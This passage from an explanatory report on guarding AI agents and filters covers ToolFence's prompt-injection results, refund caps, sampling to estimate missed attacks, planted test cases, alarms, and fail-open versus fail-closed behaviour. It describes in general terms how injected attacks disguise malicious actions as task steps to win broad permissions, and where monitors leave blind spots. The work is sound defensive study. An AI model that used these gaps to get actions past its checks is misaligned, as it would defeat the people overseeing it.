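| Full ToolFence without checks on sensitive values | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| A model judges every action, with no list | 7.0% | 42.0% |

Letting the judge add permissions raised task completion by 8.5 percentage points. The attack success rate rose by only 0.3 points, or two or three more successful attacks in 800 cases, which could easily be chance. This is good evidence that a cautious model can sometimes grant permissions with little loss of security. But the low attack rate depends heavily on the fixed checks. Removing the checks on sensitive values let nearly five times as many attacks succeed.

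The results would probably be worse against a determined attacker. The AgentDojo attacks followed six standard templates, and the AgentLAB attacks were optimized against a different model, not against ToolFence. Even so, 20% to 38% of the AgentLAB attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. Some made a malicious action look like a necessary step in the task, which could lead the judge to grant an overly broad permission.

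In a smaller test, the full checks let through 5 of 285 unauthorized actions. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking where the number came from can't reveal this kind of fraud, though a payment limit would reduce the loss.

### Limiting the damage from a miss

Such limits don't require the system to recognize an attack. A company can restrict the size of each action, the number of actions per hour, and how soon an action becomes permanent. For example, it could keep deleted files for 30 days or hold large payments overnight.

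Limits work best when harm grows with the amount of money or the number of files. They don't help much when one item can do all the harm, as with instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen.

Suppose an online shop's AI agent handles a million refund requests a month, of which 0.5% are fraudulent. A filter with a 4% miss rate and a 0.4% false block rate checks each request.

| | Paid | Blocked | Total |
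|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 200 | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 991,020 | 3,980 | 995,000 |
| Total | 991,220 | 8,780 | 1,000,000 |

If the agent can refund at most €100 automatically, the 200 missed frauds cost no more than €20,000. Without the cap, the filter's miss rate would be the same, but a single false claim for €50,000 would cost two and a half times as much.

The shop can use fixed rules for the parts of the decision that depend on facts in its records. Those records contain the price, any earlier refunds and the card the customer used, so the rules can limit the refund to the price paid and require that it go to that card. But the shop has no record of whether a vase arrived broken, so the filter has to estimate whether the customer's claim is true.

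Someone who wants €50,000 could still make 500 claims for €100 each. A limit of €200 per customer per month would force that person to use at least 250 accounts. The shop also can't rely on the 4% miss rate if fraudsters find a story that always works and share it. If all 5,000 fraudulent requests got through, the loss could reach €500,000. If the average refund were €30, the shop would refund roughly €30 million each month, and an alarm on the total might miss the loss because it would be less than 2% of that amount. Separate alarms for new accounts or individual products would be more sensitive.

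Staff also have to check requests above the cap. If 2% of requests are for more than €100 and each takes five minutes to check, staff will need about 1,670 hours a month. If a €200 cap halved that work, the shop would save about €21,000 at €25 an hour, but the maximum loss from 200 missed frauds would rise by €20,000. The saving would roughly equal the increase in maximum loss, and the higher cap might attract more fraud.

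The 3,980 honest customers whose requests the filter blocks need another way to get their refunds. The shop could ask everyone it blocks to return the item first. If 95% of the honest customers do so, 3,781 of them get their refunds. If 10% of the fraudsters also get through, perhaps by returning a different item, the shop loses up to €48,000 to 480 more frauds. That is at most about €13 for each honest customer it refunds, which may be less than it would lose if the customer left.

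### Finding the misses

In the billion-message example, the filter missed 500 messages a day, or one in two million. Someone who read messages at random would have to read about two million to find one miss. At a minute per message, that would take about 17 years of full-time work.

Measuring the miss rate this way takes even more reading. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, analyse how many items people have to label to estimate a filter's recall:

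labels needed = recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (w² × prevalence)

Here w is the standard error, a measure of how imprecise the estimate is. With a recall of 95%, a prevalence of one in 100,000 and a standard error of one percentage point, the formula gives 47.5 million labels.

Reviewers can find misses much faster by sampling messages with higher scores more often and correcting for this in the estimate. A message that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 messages. Suppose 400 of the 500 misses are among the million messages that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers read 10,000 of those at random, they will find about four misses, which count as 400.

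The other 100 misses are scattered among nearly a billion messages with lower scores. If reviewers read 10,000 of those, they will almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to about 300,000 misses. Sampling by score is therefore good at finding attacks that the filter scored as suspicious, but poor at finding those it confidently scored as harmless. Meta has a similar difficulty estimating how often people view very rare kinds of prohibited content, and can give only an upper limit.

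Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates how it selects items to label after each batch of labels. It gives every relevant item some chance of being selected, so the estimate eventually approaches the true value. After 2,000 labels, it was the most accurate method, or tied for it, on all but one of the datasets. On one dataset, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that favored informative items. But even the rarest class in these tests made up about one item in 3,400, so the results are weaker evidence about misses that occur once in two million messages.

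Pinterest uses a related method to measure the share of a given day's views that went to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A language model labels the sampled content, which makes large samples affordable but adds the model's own errors.

Leaving out unfinished reviews may also make harm look rarer than it is if harmful items take longer to check. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019) describes this problem and recommends waiting until few reviews are missing.

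### Planted test cases

A company can also plant attacks in its traffic and count how many get through. The shop could send fake refund claims from test accounts that can't receive money. With 1,000 planted frauds a month and a 4% miss rate, it should expect about 40 misses, give or take 12. If the miss rate doubled, about 80 would get through, which would be a clear warning. With only 100 planted frauds, doubling the miss rate would raise the expected misses from four to eight, and an increase that small could easily be chance.

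Planted cases test the whole system, including its connections and settings, but only against attacks that somebody thought of. The company should add new ones after each incident and keep some out of the filter's training data. The labels also have to be right. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a set of examples that experts chose, which Pinterest uses to compare language models and check the quality of its prevalence figures.

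### Appeals and alarms

False blocks are much easier to study because the company knows which requests it blocked. If the shop checked a random 500 of its 8,780 blocked requests, it could estimate the number of false blocks to within about 10%. Appeals are a less reliable measure, but they get individual customers their money and can reveal a new problem quickly. Whoever decides an appeal shouldn't see the filter's score first.

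An alarm on the flag rate can show that traffic has changed. The shop's filter normally flags about 293 requests a day. If requests are independent, the number will stay between about 242 and 344 on nearly all days. If fraud doubled, the filter would flag about 160 more requests a day and set off the alarm. But if the miss rate doubled from 4% to 8%, it would flag only about seven fewer a day, too small a drop to distinguish from normal variation. The shop therefore needs the planted cases as well.

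An alarm also needs a planned response. Meta's system checks more cases if labels look wrong, and stops changing the classifier if quality falls in two successive rounds. If the labels or categories themselves seem broken, it halts and refers the problem to a person. The shop could lower the refund cap until someone finds the cause.

### When the filter is down

A system "fails open" if it lets requests through when its filter isn't working, and "fails closed" if it blocks them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service fails open, according to the company's *Content filtering overview*. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The reply has the usual success code, so the application has to check for a separate error message to find out that the content wasn't filtered.

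Claude Code fails closed, and it can stop the agent's turn if Anthropic's server returns no verdict ten times in a row.

An action that nobody can undo should fail closed, because an attacker may be able to cause an outage or wait for one. For refunds, failing closed can mean only a delay. The shop receives about 1,400 requests an hour, of which about seven are fraudulent. With the €100 cap, paying every request during an hour-long outage would normally cost at most about €700 in fraud, but the cost could be much higher if fraudsters noticed the outage and sent thousands of claims. Holding the requests for that hour would do little harm.

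Holding refund requests for several days would hurt many honest customers. For long outages, the shop could prepare a fixed rule to pay small refunds when the courier's records confirm a lost parcel, and hold all other requests. A chat service can't hold messages for long, so it might switch to a simpler backup filter whose error rates it has already measured, and refuse requests on the most dangerous subjects.

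The company should practise this by switching the filter off in a test environment and sending a planted attack. That would show, for example, whether the code treats a missing score as zero.
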